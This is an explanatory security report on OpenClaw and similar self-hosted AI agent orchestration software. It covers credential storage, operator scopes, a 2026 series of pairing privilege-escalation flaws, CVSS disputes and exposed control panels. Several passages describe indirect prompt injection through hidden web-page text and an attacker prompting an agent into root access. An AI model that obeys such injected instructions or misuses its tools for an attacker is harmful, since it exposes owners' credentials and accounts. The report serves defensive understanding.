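# Security Risks of Self-Hosted AI Agent Orchestration Software

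## What a self-hosted agent orchestration layer does and what it holds

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to send an email, edit a file or search a company's records. An agent orchestration layer is the software that passes messages between the model, its tools, stored credentials and outside services, and controls what may run. People usually call the model and this software together an AI agent. The layer is self-hosted when its users run it on machines they control, such as a laptop, a small computer at home or a rented server.

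Quite different kinds of programs do this job. Langflow is a workflow builder. Its users assemble an AI application by connecting boxes on a canvas, where each box represents a model, a prompt, a data source or a piece of code. Flowise is similar. n8n began as a tool for automating work between business applications, and its workflows can now include AI agents. Paperclip manages teams of agents, each with a role and tasks. kagent runs agents inside Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage programs across a cluster of servers. LiteLLM is a model gateway, a server that lets applications reach many model providers through a single programming interface.

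OpenClaw, a personal agent that its owner talks to through ordinary chat apps, shows how the parts fit together.

### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It was originally called Warelay and first drew wide attention as Clawdbot. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and then OpenClaw within days. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), a study of 470 security advisories, reports that the project passed 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch as OpenClaw. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced a non-profit foundation to look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026.

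In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger recalls an experiment on his own Mac and describes a design for "one trusted person per agent". Companies now run the same software in production, but many of its defaults suit a single owner's computer much better than a shared server.

### One request, from message to reply

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven components: channels, the gateway, plug-ins and skills, the agent runtime, memory, the model provider and local execution. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats and defences, lists nearly the same components under slightly different names. Suppose the owner asks the agent on Telegram to summarise a report in the downloads folder and compare it with the prices on a supplier's website.

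The message goes first to Telegram's own servers. A channel adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles one messaging platform, collects it from there with a bot token. A token is a secret string that stands in for a login, and whoever presents it gets the access that goes with it. The adapter then looks for the sender's account on an allowlist. The sender gives no password to OpenClaw at this point, so the owner is relying on Telegram to have identified the account correctly and on the adapter to check the right field. The second assumption has often failed: Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large family of flaws to adapters that relied on identity fields which users can change on the platform. Where the owner has chosen the pairing policy for a channel, an unknown sender receives a short code, and OpenClaw leaves the message unprocessed until the owner approves. (The developers use the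 word "pairing" both for this and for its more usual meaning, the approval of a new device that wants to connect to the gateway.)

The gateway is the central server, which authenticates connections and routes requests. It queues each message under a session key, a label that identifies the conversation by combining the agent, the channel and the correspondent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that this key only routes messages and does not establish what a person is allowed to do. Anyone whose messages reach the queue shares the agent's full authority over its tools. A colleague on the allowlist can therefore make the agent do whatever the owner can make it do by chat, unless the owner has set narrower rules.

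Next the agent runtime prepares the model's input. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, it opens the session, loads the installed skills and the owner's files of standing instructions, and selects a model and an "auth profile", the stored credential for that model's provider. A skill is an add-on consisting of written instructions and sometimes code, often from a third party. The runtime gives a loaded skill the same authority as the operator's own instructions. The input also includes memory, in the form of earlier conversation and text files that the agent can write to and read back in later sessions. Wang and colleagues point out that misleading content in memory can keep influencing an agent's behaviour long after the original source has disappeared.

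The runtime then sends all of this to the model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, using the owner's API key or a similar token. The provider's response may contain a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In this case the tool reads a file. An agent differs from a chatbot in this step, because the model's text determines what a computer does next.

Before anything runs, the runtime validates the arguments against a schema. This check can confirm that a file path is text, but not that the agent should open the file. The runtime carries out file reads and web fetches itself. A shell command meant for the user's machine goes back through the gateway to the local execution component, a privileged process on that machine, which checks the command's text against an allowlist and looks up any approval before executing it. On a default installation with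 a single owner, however, OpenClaw allows commands on the host without asking for approval, which the maintainers describe as an intentional choice for convenience.

OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether tools run in a sandbox by default. A diagram in *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* labels a Docker sandbox, an isolated environment for running tools, as the default. But *Where things live on disk* warns that tools can reach files elsewhere on the host unless the owner enables sandboxing, and in version 2.0 the sandbox is off by default. Without it, a command runs with the rights of the operating-system account that started the process, so it needs no further credential to read any file that account can read.

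The runtime receives the file's contents, adds them to the conversation and calls the model again. The model's next output is a call to fetch the supplier's web page. Because the page comes from an outside source, OpenClaw encloses its text in randomly generated tags and adds a security notice. The tags mark where the outside content begins and ends, but they do not block a later tool call. Once the model produces a final answer, the runtime saves a transcript and the channel adapter posts the reply to Telegram with the same bot token it used to collect the request.

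### Addresses, tokens and scopes

Besides chat, the gateway accepts direct connections from command-line programs and from the administrative interface, which the owner uses to configure and control the system. Phones and other computers can also connect as "nodes", which can give the agent access to functions such as the camera, screen recording and location.

Two settings, the port and the bind address, determine who can attempt such a connection. The port is a number that distinguishes services on the same machine, and OpenClaw's gateway uses 18789 by default. The bind address determines which of the machine's network addresses the server listens on. If it is set to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect directly. If it is set to 0.0.0.0, the server listens on all the machine's IPv4 addresses, so anyone whose traffic can reach the machine can try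 to connect. On a rented server without a firewall, that can include anyone on the internet.

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* gives loopback as the default listening address. OpenClaw makes an exception for containers, packages in which a program runs with its own isolated files and network, because a server listening only on loopback inside a container is normally out of reach even for the machine that hosts it. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* says that when OpenClaw detects that it is running in a container and the owner has not specified where it should listen, it listens on 0.0.0.0. OpenClaw's *Security* calls this exception deliberate and tells owners to combine it with authentication.

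Authentication establishes who is connecting, and authorization determines what they may do. OpenClaw's gateway authenticates a connection with a shared token or password, or through a trusted service that has already identified the user. Each device also has a cryptographic identity, which it proves by signing a fresh random value with the matching key. A new device needs approval before the gateway issues it its own token, although OpenClaw can automatically approve a direct loopback connection for the convenience of someone working on the same machine.

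Authorization then depends on scopes, named permissions that the gateway attaches to a user, device or token. These are the main ones in OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| operator.read | Viewing status, logs and sessions |
| operator.write | Sending messages, invoking tools and relaying commands to nodes; includes operator.read |
| operator.pairing | Listing, approving and removing devices; rotating and revoking their access |
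| operator.approvals | Handling requests to approve commands and plug-in actions |
| operator.admin | All of the above, as well as changing the configuration and installing updates |

These divisions do not restrict anyone who calls the gateway's web interface with the shared token. The caller receives the full default set of scopes, including operator.admin, and OpenClaw's *Network exposure* states that requesting a narrower set does not reduce it. A leaked token is therefore enough to give an attacker complete control. The maintainers describe scopes as a guardrail among people who already trust each other, and recommend separate gateways for people who do not.

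In an OpenClaw flaw from early 2026, authentication worked but authorization failed. GitLab's *Mutating internal /allowlist chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* describes how a caller who had properly logged in with operator.write could make lasting changes to the list of people allowed to message the agent. Comparable commands required operator.admin, but this one did not. This is privilege escalation, in which a user gains more permissions than they were granted. Version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw.

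### How the severity of a flaw becomes a number

GitLab's entry is an advisory, a published notice of a security flaw. Many advisories carry a CVE number, a public identifier that lets researchers, vendors and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. Advisories usually rate severity with a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it does.

The allowlist flaw scored 6.5 under version 3.1 of CVSS, which is medium severity. The high band starts at 7.0 and the critical band at 9.0. An attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, under ordinary conditions and without any action by a victim, but needed a login with limited rights. These facts give an exploitability value of about 2.8. The attacker could alter data, so the flaw was scored as a serious loss of integrity, with no loss of confidentiality or interruption of service. This gives an impact value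 of about 3.6. The two values add up to a little over 6.4, which the formula rounds up to 6.5. If the attacker had needed no login, the flaw would have scored 7.5.

Base scores like this one rate a flaw by itself and do not reflect how many vulnerable servers are publicly accessible. They also leave out which other accounts an attacker could enter with the credentials stored on one of those servers, which is a large omission for orchestration software.

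### What the layer holds

The software has to store credentials so that it can act on its owner's behalf without asking for a password each time. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what accumulates in its directory on the host. The main configuration file may contain the gateway's token. Other files and databases hold the WhatsApp login, the credentials for model providers, and access tokens for outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models. Tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack may be in the configuration or in a separate secret store. Transcripts contain private messages, command output and any passwords pasted into a chat. The sandbox's working folders can collect copies of files that tools have handled.

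The developers advise owners to assume that anything in this directory may be secret, and to set file permissions so that only one operating-system user can read it. These permissions keep out other users of the machine but help less against misuse of the agent, which often runs as that same user. Owners can replace a password in the configuration with a reference to a secret kept elsewhere, but according to the OpenClaw documentation, an agent with file or shell tools can still read any plaintext copy it can reach. Sandboxing the tools limits what the agent can reach, but OpenClaw runs the gateway process outside the sandbox in every mode, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway can bypass the sandbox altogether.

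A break-in therefore rarely affects only the machine. An intruder who copies the stored tokens can often use them from another computer until the owner revokes them, and reinstalling the software does not revoke them.

### Running commands and steering the model

Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. In most server software, any way for a visitor to do this is a fault, but many people install agents to run commands at a user's request. Steinberger complains of reports that amount to "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE", and the complaint is fair up to a point. The useful test is whether someone without the operator's authority can get commands to run, for example by bypassing the login or through an overly broad permission.

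Prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, makes that test harder to apply. An attacker can do this directly, by sending the agent a message, or indirectly, by putting the instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads while working. Wang and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a page whose hidden text tells it to disclose information from its context. The supplier's website in the Telegram request could contain similar text, and the owner's report would already be in the conversation when the agent read the site. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, lists both forms among the common techniques in its investigation of OpenClaw incidents.

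OpenClaw's maintainers do not count prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability. They close such reports unless the attacker also gets around a policy, a login or the sandbox. They argue that owners should assume the model can be manipulated, and should limit who can talk to the agent and what it can touch. Suwansathit and colleagues give injection more weight, treating it as a separate stage of attack, "context manipulation", because an attacker who controls what the model reads may not need to run code or defeat any other check. Both expect some injections to succeed, but the maintainers' position depends on limits being in place, and an installation that runs commands on the host without approval or a sandbox has few of them. An attacker there may have no further barrier to bypass, so the maintainers' rule is a poor guide to how much harm an injection can do.

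### Why people self-host, and what stays with others

People run this software themselves to keep files and conversation history on their own disks, switch between models, read and change the source code, and give an agent access to devices at home or systems inside a company network. Some also want to avoid another subscription. But they take on work that a vendor would otherwise do. The operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas the fix in OpenClaw 2026.3.24 protected only owners who installed it. Owners also have to choose the bind address, maintain the firewall and replace leaked tokens.

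Much of a self-hosted system still runs on other companies' servers. OpenClaw keeps its sessions, memory files and configuration on the host by default, but it sends prompts to the model provider, and the chat platforms store messages on their own servers. An owner with enough computing power can keep prompts on their own hardware by running a model locally, but messages sent over Telegram or Slack still pass through those platforms.

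Add-ons also involve outsiders, since the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, usually come from people the owner has never met. The marketplace scans submissions, but OpenClaw acknowledges that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's privileges. The companies behind the connected accounts, such as mail and messaging providers, can also suspend an account, change its interface or withdraw a token, regardless of who owns the computer the agent runs on.

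## OpenClaw device pairing: how the lowest permission became administrator access

An OpenClaw owner can give another person or device partial control of a gateway by granting only some of its scopes. A flaw that came to light in March 2026 let a caller with operator.pairing, the scope for managing devices, gain full control of the gateway by approving a new device that had asked for operator.admin. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers, listed the flaw as CVE-2026-33579. It was one of more than a dozen flaws in how OpenClaw approves devices and checks scopes that the developers fixed between February and May 2026.

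### How a device gets its permissions

Every program connects to the gateway as either a node or an operator. Operators are the programs that control the gateway, such as the command line, the administrative interface and automation scripts.

The operator.pairing scope includes no other scope, so someone who holds only that scope can manage devices but cannot read a conversation, message the agent or change a setting. Operator scopes are not ranked in a single order, so "low" here means that the permission covers very little.

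When a new device connects, it sends its login token, signature, role and requested scopes in one message, according to OpenClaw's description of the protocol. The signature proves only that the device holds the matching key, and the scopes are only a request. An owner can prepare a phone for this step with the /pair command on Telegram, according to OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide. The command produces a setup code that contains the gateway's address and a short-lived login token.

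The gateway then keeps the request pending until a caller with operator.pairing approves or rejects it, for example from the command line or by typing /pair approve in a chat. According to *protocol.md* from openskynet, an offshoot of OpenClaw, an approved device receives a token tied to the connection's role and scopes. The device presents this token each time it reconnects. If it needs broader access, it has to file a new request, and the earlier approval stays unchanged.

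Owners can set the gateway to automatically approve new nodes that connect from listed network addresses and request no scopes. A person must still decide whether to approve each operator device. Approving one grants permissions over the gateway, so the software has to limit which permissions the approver can grant.

### The subset rule

Let A be the set of scopes that the approver holds, including everything those scopes imply, and let R be the set that the device requests. The gateway should approve the device only if

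R ⊆ A

which means that every scope in R is also in A. In the words of OpenClaw's documentation, an approval "can only mint or preserve scopes the caller already holds".

Suppose a colleague holds only operator.pairing, and a tablet requests operator.admin:

A = {operator.pairing}
R = {operator.admin}

With the check in place, the gateway finds a scope in R that is missing from A and refuses. The colleague could still approve a device that requested only operator.pairing, but not one that requested operator.read. Reading the gateway's status is far less dangerous than managing its devices, but the rule checks only whether the approver holds each requested scope. An administrator holds every scope and can approve any operator device.

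Without the check, the gateway verifies only that operator.pairing is in A, which it is, so the tablet receives everything in R. If the colleague controls the tablet, they can now use every scope in either set (A ∪ R). This gives them complete control, because operator.admin implies every other scope.

If every approval in a chain follows the rule, the first new device holds a subset of A, any device it approves holds a subset of that subset, and so on, so no device in the chain can gain a scope that the original approver lacked. A single unchecked approval is enough to break this guarantee, because later checks cannot distinguish the resulting device from a legitimate administrator.

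Nobody yet has the authority to approve a gateway's first administrator, so OpenClaw makes an exception for a short-lived, single-use credential that the owner creates on the gateway's own machine. This credential can give a browser the full set of scopes.

The other is a request that names no scopes. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the request passes the test whoever approves it. But in OpenClaw, a device that is repairing an existing pairing can leave the list empty and inherit its old scopes, which may include operator.admin. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-53852, describes how a re-pairing request with an empty list could skip the check. The comparison has to use the scopes the device will end up with. According to OpenClaw's documentation, approving such a repair now requires operator.admin if the old token had that scope.

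### CVE-2026-33579 step by step

OpenClaw uses operator.pairing to determine whether a caller may approve devices at all. The subset rule should determine whether that caller may grant the particular scopes in an approval. The function that applies this rule is in OpenClaw's core, and several parts of the program use it. It depends on those parts to pass it the approving caller's scopes.

The /pair approve command belongs to a plug-in that comes with OpenClaw. GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), a public database's copy of the project's advisory, traces the flaw to the plug-in's call to the core. (GHSA numbers are GitHub's own identifiers for advisories.) The sequence runs as follows:

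1. A device asks to pair as an operator with operator.admin, and the gateway stores the request as pending.
2. A caller who holds operator.pairing but not operator.admin approves it with /pair approve.
3. The plug-in accepts the command, because the caller may manage devices.
4. The plug-in asks the core to approve the device but does not pass on the caller's scopes.
5. The core has no set A to compare with R, and approves the request.
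6. The gateway issues the device a token with operator.admin.

Version 2026.3.28 fixed the flaw by passing the caller's scopes to the core. The change was eight lines of code, according to developer Wu Long's blog post *When /pair approve Bypasses the Scope Guard*.

The fix points to a larger weakness in the core function, which evidently treated a missing list of scopes as permission to proceed. If the function had rejected such calls, the omission would have broken /pair approve for everyone, including administrators, and the developers would probably have noticed as soon as they tried it.

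The advisory describes the caller as having pairing privileges but no administrative ones. A caller who types the command into the gateway's own chat probably also needs operator.write, because OpenClaw's documentation lists the gateway's method for sending chat messages under that scope. This does not change the result of the subset test, because {operator.pairing, operator.write} does not contain operator.admin either.

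### One repair after another

The earliest of the related flaws, CVE-2026-32042, affected only versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, a client that logged in with the gateway's shared token could attach a new device identity and request the operator.admin scope. The gateway checked the login but granted the scope without checking whether the client was entitled to it, and before anyone had approved the device. Since version 2026.2.25, such a device has to go through pairing.

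In March, researchers reported a way to get from operator.pairing to operator.admin without approving any device. The gateway can rotate a device's token, replacing it with a new one. *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc*, the security company Averlon's copy of the advisory, describes how a caller with only operator.pairing could rotate the token of a device already approved for operator.admin and obtain an administrator's token. The gateway evidently limited the new token to the permissions approved for the device, when it should have limited it to those the caller held. A GitHub advisory of March 12 gives 2026.3.11 as the fixed version.

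The setup code also had a separate vulnerability, CVE-2026-32987. WASOC's *OpenClaw Authentication Bypass and Privilege Escalation* (2026), a notice from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, explains that the gateway could verify the same code twice before anyone approved the device. The second verification could change the pending request to one for operator.admin. An approver who had looked at the request before the change could then have granted more access than it had shown. The notice lists versions up to 2026.3.13 as affected.

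The fix for CVE-2026-35639 introduced the subset rule. Until then, anyone with operator.pairing could use device.pair.approve, the gateway's own method for approving devices, to grant scopes they did not have. GCVE's *GHSA-HF68-49FM-59CQ* (2026) describes two changes in version 2026.3.22: the method now passes on the caller's scopes, and the core function rejects any request that exceeds them. But the developers did not change the separate route by which the chat command /pair approve reached the same core function. An owner who read the advisory on March 26 and upgraded to 2026.3.24 was still open to the same escalation through that command. The chat route had probably never been closed, since the later advisory lists every earlier version as affected, although its title refers to a path that "reopened" the problem.

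Clients could also get around approval by reconnecting. Averlon's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* describes how OpenClaw's automatic approval of local connections also covered requests for more scopes. When a paired device reconnected locally with the shared login and requested them, the gateway silently approved the upgrade, even from operator.read to operator.admin. The fix requires explicit approval for any broader scope. Mondoo's *Gateway Backend Reconnect lets Non-Admin Operator Scopes Self-Claim operator.admin* describes a similar exemption for clients that labelled themselves as backend services, which let them skip pairing and claim operator.admin when they reconnected.

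CVE-2026-35669 let an attacker gain administrator access without requesting operator.admin. Plug-ins can add their own web addresses to the gateway, which can check the login of anyone who calls those addresses. GCVE's *GHSA-QM2M-28PF-HGJW* (2026) explains that the gateway then gave the plug-in's code permissions that always included operator.admin, whatever scopes the caller had. The plug-in could therefore carry out administrative actions for callers who had no right to them. The fix limits these permissions to the caller's own, and according to OpenClaw's current documentation, an ordinary plug-in address starts with operator.write at most.

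The advisories for the silent reconnect, the backend exemption and the plug-in addresses all name 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version, but that release does not seem to exist. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) lists 2026.3.24 as the last version before the fix in 2026.3.28, so owners most likely could not install any of these fixes until 2026.3.28.

The same release fixed CVE-2026-33577, a similar escalation involving nodes. A connecting node declares which commands it offers, some of which run programs on its machine. GCVE's *GHSA-2X4X-CC5G-QMMG* (2026) reports that the gateway did not consistently check whether the approver held every scope the node requested, so an operator with few rights could approve a node with broad ones. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, operator.pairing is enough to approve a node with no commands, ordinary commands also require operator.write, and commands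 that run programs require operator.admin.

Unlike the earlier flaws, which gave operators too much access, CVE-2026-41378 gave a paired node too much access to the gateway. A paired node can send the gateway an event that contains a request for the agent. OSV's *GHSA-gjm7-hw8f-73rq* (2026) describes how the agent carried out such requests with access to more tools on the gateway than the node's own methods allowed. Rapid7, a security company, summarises the outcome as remote code execution on the gateway. An attacker who took over a phone or spare computer that the owner had connected as a node could use it to get into the gateway. Version 2026.3.31 fixed the flaw.

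The fixes to node approval then needed further fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* covers a version of the node approval method that accepted operator.write where it should have required operator.pairing. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42432* describes paired nodes that could reconnect with new commands for running programs, without an administrator's approval. Version 2026.4.8 fixed both flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-32905* (2026) records a flaw that let people who were allowed to chat with the agent, but did not own it, issue setup codes for new devices. Version 2026.5.4 fixed it in May. Miggo's *GHSA-83w9-h5wv-j9xm* describes another flaw, fixed in version 2026.5.27, that let a reconnecting node alter its pairing record and so change which scopes its approval required.

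A caller could thus obtain permissions by logging in, reconnecting, rotating a token, calling a plug-in, typing a chat command or approving a node, and the developers had to check permissions correctly in each place. Their fixes tended to close only the reported path. An outside team, AntAISecurityLab, reported three flaws that remained in neighbouring paths after the March 22 repair: one in /pair approve, one in node approval and one that led from a node to the gateway.

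OpenClaw's current documentation also describes a restriction that would have limited the damage from a missing subset check. A paired device without operator.admin can see and manage only its own entry in the device list. A caller using such a device's token therefore has no authority over anyone else's pending request, whatever scopes that request contains.

### What operator.admin gives an attacker

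An attacker with operator.admin can change the sandbox settings that limit what the agent's tools can reach, approve high-risk requests and instruct the agent as its owner would. The attacker can then have the agent use any account it is connected to, for example to send mail from the owner's address without needing the mail password.

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw incidents includes a case that did not involve the pairing flaws but shows what such access allows. A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet and, through them, read credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also obtained root access, the highest level of privilege, inside the container running OpenClaw by prompting the agent in the chat interface to use its skills. This last step required no separate flaw in the server software.

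The container limited an attacker's commands to its own files and network, at least at first. An installation that runs directly on a laptop has no such boundary, so by default the commands run with the rights of the owner's account.

According to Averlon's copy of the token rotation advisory, an attacker with an administrator's token could also change the rules for approving commands on a connected machine, or node, and then run commands on it. Even with no nodes connected, the attacker had administrative control of the gateway.

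Upgrading OpenClaw does not necessarily end such an intrusion. A device's permissions come from its pairing record, which persists, and a device approved by an attacker looks like any other. None of the advisories describes a fix that removes these devices. Owners who ran an affected version with several users would therefore also need to check the list of paired devices, remove any they do not recognise, and replace the credentials an administrator could have read.

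### Between the patch and the CVE listing

According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the project published its advisory for the /pair approve flaw on March 29, 2026. The advisory named 2026.3.28 as the fixed version. VulnCheck published the CVE record on March 31 at 14:10 UTC, and GitHub's staff reviewed the advisory for the company's general database at 23:50 that night.

The flaw was public for two days before it had a CVE listing. Owners who followed the project's releases could upgrade on March 29, but companies that rely on scanners to check their software against CVE records could not detect the flaw that way until March 31. Attackers did not need to wait for the listing, because OpenClaw's source code is public and the fix was titled "Pairing: forward caller scopes during approval".

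The first listings were also not much help. On the afternoon of March 31, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), a page on a tracking service, said there was no vendor fix or workaround, but directly below recommended upgrading to version 2026.3.28.

The two-day delay was short compared with those for other flaws in this series. GitHub published an advisory for CVE-2026-32042 on March 3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-32042* (2026) dates the CVE record to March 21, 18 days later. OSV's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* (2026) dates the advisory for the silent reconnect to March 27, and OSV's *CVE-2026-35625* (2026) dates the CVE record for the same flaw to April 9. The advisory for the plug-in flaw also came out on March 27, and OSV's *CVE-2026-35669* (2026) dates its CVE record to April 10. For CVE-2026-41378, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its entry 25 days after GitHub reviewed the advisory.

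The March 27 advisories may have left a more serious gap by disclosing two ways to become an administrator before owners could install a fix. They listed 2026.3.24, which was still vulnerable, as the latest published version, and the fixed release they named does not appear in the list of versions. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly follow the calendar, so the release with the fixes probably came out a day or so later.

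### The dispute over severity

CVE-2026-32042, the flaw with self-declared scopes, has a severity score of 5.3 in GitHub's advisory and 8.7 in VulnCheck's CVE record. Both scores use CVSS version 4.0 and are for a network attack by someone with a limited login, but they differ on the damage. GitHub counted only a minor loss of integrity, while VulnCheck counted a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that the attacker could read data, alter it and interrupt the service.

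The low score of 5.3 is more defensible for this flaw because it fits how OpenClaw describes trust. The attacker needed the gateway's shared token, which already grants operator.admin on several of the gateway's web interfaces, so they gained little by skipping pairing. VulnCheck's score fits an owner who had shared the token but relied on pairing to withhold administrative rights. OpenClaw's documentation gives that owner little reason to expect such protection.

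The same argument does not work for CVE-2026-33579. A caller there could hold a device token limited to operator.pairing without ever having seen the shared token, so gaining operator.admin was a real gain. The scores for this flaw have nevertheless varied a good deal. OpenCVE's log shows that the record began on March 31 with a score of 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1, which assumed that the attacker needed no login. That assumption was a mistake, because the accompanying description already mentioned a caller with pairing privileges. About three and a half hours later, the score fell to 8.1. Requiring a limited login lowered it from 9.8 to 8.8, and no longer counting interruption of service lowered it the rest of the way. NVD's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) shows that VulnCheck made the same correction to the node approval flaw that day.

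Later scores went back up. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33579*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, lists 9.9 under CVSS 3.1, and OSV lists 9.4 under CVSS 4.0. Both scores assume the attacker needs a limited login, but they also count serious damage to systems beyond the gateway, which seems right for software meant to act on other systems.

Scorers also disagreed about the node approval flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) gives it 8.6, and Mondoo's *GHSA-2x4x-cc5g-qmmg* gives it 4.9. The lower score is based on the assumption that an attacker could alter data but not read it, and on the lack of any reported exploit. Anyone using a cut-off of 7.0 to decide what to patch first would have treated the flaw as urgent under OSV's score but not under Mondoo's.

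These numbers don't measure how many installations have a user who could exploit the flaw. Exploiting CVE-2026-33579 requires a caller who has operator.pairing but lacks operator.admin. If one person owns a gateway and administers it from every device, there is no such caller, and the flaw gives an outsider no way in. The maintainers made a similar point when they kept CVE-2026-41378 at high, calling a critical rating "overstated" because the attacker needed a node that was already trusted and paired.

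This objection is sound for many home installations, but limited permissions don't always belong to a second person. An owner may also give a limited token to a script or a shared tablet so that a stolen token would do little harm. CVE-2026-33579 removed some of that protection. If a gateway accepts connections without any login, a stranger who can reach it may be able to declare the scopes they want without needing a flaw in pairing.

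The flaw matters most when people with different rights share a gateway, which goes against the developers' design of one trusted person per agent. Yet the project rated the escalations from operator.pairing to operator.admin as critical in its advisories, and the token rotation flaw received the maximum score of 10. OpenClaw has since added named roles for teams, with separate limits on sessions, agents and scopes, which will encourage more owners to share a gateway. The documentation for these roles still recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust each other, which is good advice given how often the checks failed in the spring of 2026.

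There is little sign that attackers used the pairing flaws. On March 31, OpenCVE's log recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-33579. On May 25, GCVE's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) listed about a 0.02 percent chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days, as estimated by a statistical model called EPSS. But attacks of this kind could easily go unreported, because a misused approval leaves only an ordinary-looking entry in a device list, often on a private machine whose owner never checks the list.

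## Control panels open to the internet: what the scans of 2026 found

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who founded the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called, that anyone on the internet could open in a browser. The control panel is the software's web-based administrative interface. This was the case in MITRE's investigation that led to root access inside a container, and MITRE dates the disclosure to January 25. In *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), O'Reilly attributed the exposure to misconfiguration and to development settings that owners had left in place.

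Krebs on Security (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that a visitor could read the credentials in the configuration file and download months of private messages and attachments from every connected chat platform. The visitor could also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, or copy data out through connected accounts in what looked like the agent's normal traffic. They could filter messages or rewrite replies before the owner saw them, which would make an intrusion hard to notice.

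Constantinescu (2026) writes in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* that many owners had secured their panels properly, but a few panels let strangers run commands on the host without logging in. According to HackingPassion, a personal blog, O'Reilly found more than 1,800 panels within seconds on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Eight were completely open, 47 had a working login, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

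### How a local panel becomes public

The most direct way to expose a control panel to the internet is to have the gateway listen on 0.0.0.0 on a rented server without a firewall. At home, the same setting usually opens the panel only to other devices in the house, because most home routers drop incoming connections that no device inside requested. Many people rent servers for their agents because agents have to stay on to answer messages. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026), a study by an internet-scanning company, found most of the reachable panels at large cloud providers.

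An owner who runs the panel in Docker, the most widely used container software, has to publish the panel's port to open it from outside the container. Docker then forwards connections from a port on the host to the one in the container. Unless the owner restricts this, Docker accepts those connections on all the host's addresses. OpenClaw warns in its documentation that the traffic passes through Docker's forwarding rules as well as the host's usual rules for incoming connections, so an owner may have blocked the port with UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, and still have a public panel. OpenClaw recommends adding rules where Docker applies them first, then scanning the server's public address for open ports.

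A panel can also become public even when the gateway listens only on loopback. Owners often put a reverse proxy such as nginx or Caddy in front of the gateway, for instance to add a domain name and encryption. The proxy receives each visitor's connection and opens a second one to the gateway. If both run on the same machine, the second connection comes from 127.0.0.1, so a visitor from the internet looks local to the gateway. OpenClaw gives local connections special treatment, including automatic approval of new devices.

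Proxies can pass on the visitor's real address in a header, a line of information attached to the request. Clawdbot's trustedProxies setting listed the proxies whose headers it should accept, and owners who had not filled it in were exposed. O'Reilly contributed the fix under the name orlyjamie. He and Steinberger explain in their note on the change that the gateway had treated every outside connection through an unlisted proxy as local, which could bypass the login and approve an attacker's device. After the fix, the gateway treated a connection as remote if it carried a forwarding header from an unlisted proxy. The changelog in Clawdbot's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* places the fix just after version 2026.1.24-2.

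The same mistake turned up elsewhere in the program. NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* describes a plug-in for the messaging tool BlueBubbles that accepted any request from the loopback address without asking for the password its owner had set, including outside requests that came through a reverse proxy. Version 2026.2.12 fixed it. Setting trustedProxies did not fully prevent this kind of bypass either, because visitors can send their own forwarding headers. OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) reports that before version 2026.3.22, outsiders could forge these headers to appear local and bypass the login for the canvas, where the agent displays web pages. Owners can reduce this risk by having the proxy overwrite any forwarding header it receives, as OpenClaw now advises. Current versions also reject logins through an unlisted proxy on the same machine, even when the visitor has the right token.

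### What OpenClaw listened on by default

News reports in February blamed the exposure on a careless default. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* and SiliconANGLE (2026) both say that OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0 by default, in their coverage of research by SecurityScorecard, a security ratings company. That was true of the standard Docker setup, but not of an ordinary installation of the version current at the time.

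OpenClaw Lab's *Gateway security* reproduces documentation from the few days when the project was called Moltbot. According to that documentation, the gateway listens on loopback by default and requires a token or password for any other address. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a review sympathetic to the project, checked the code of version 2026.2.6-3 and found that a gateway installed directly on a machine used loopback if the owner had not chosen an address. The Docker configuration file set the gateway to listen on the local network, which inside a container means all interfaces.

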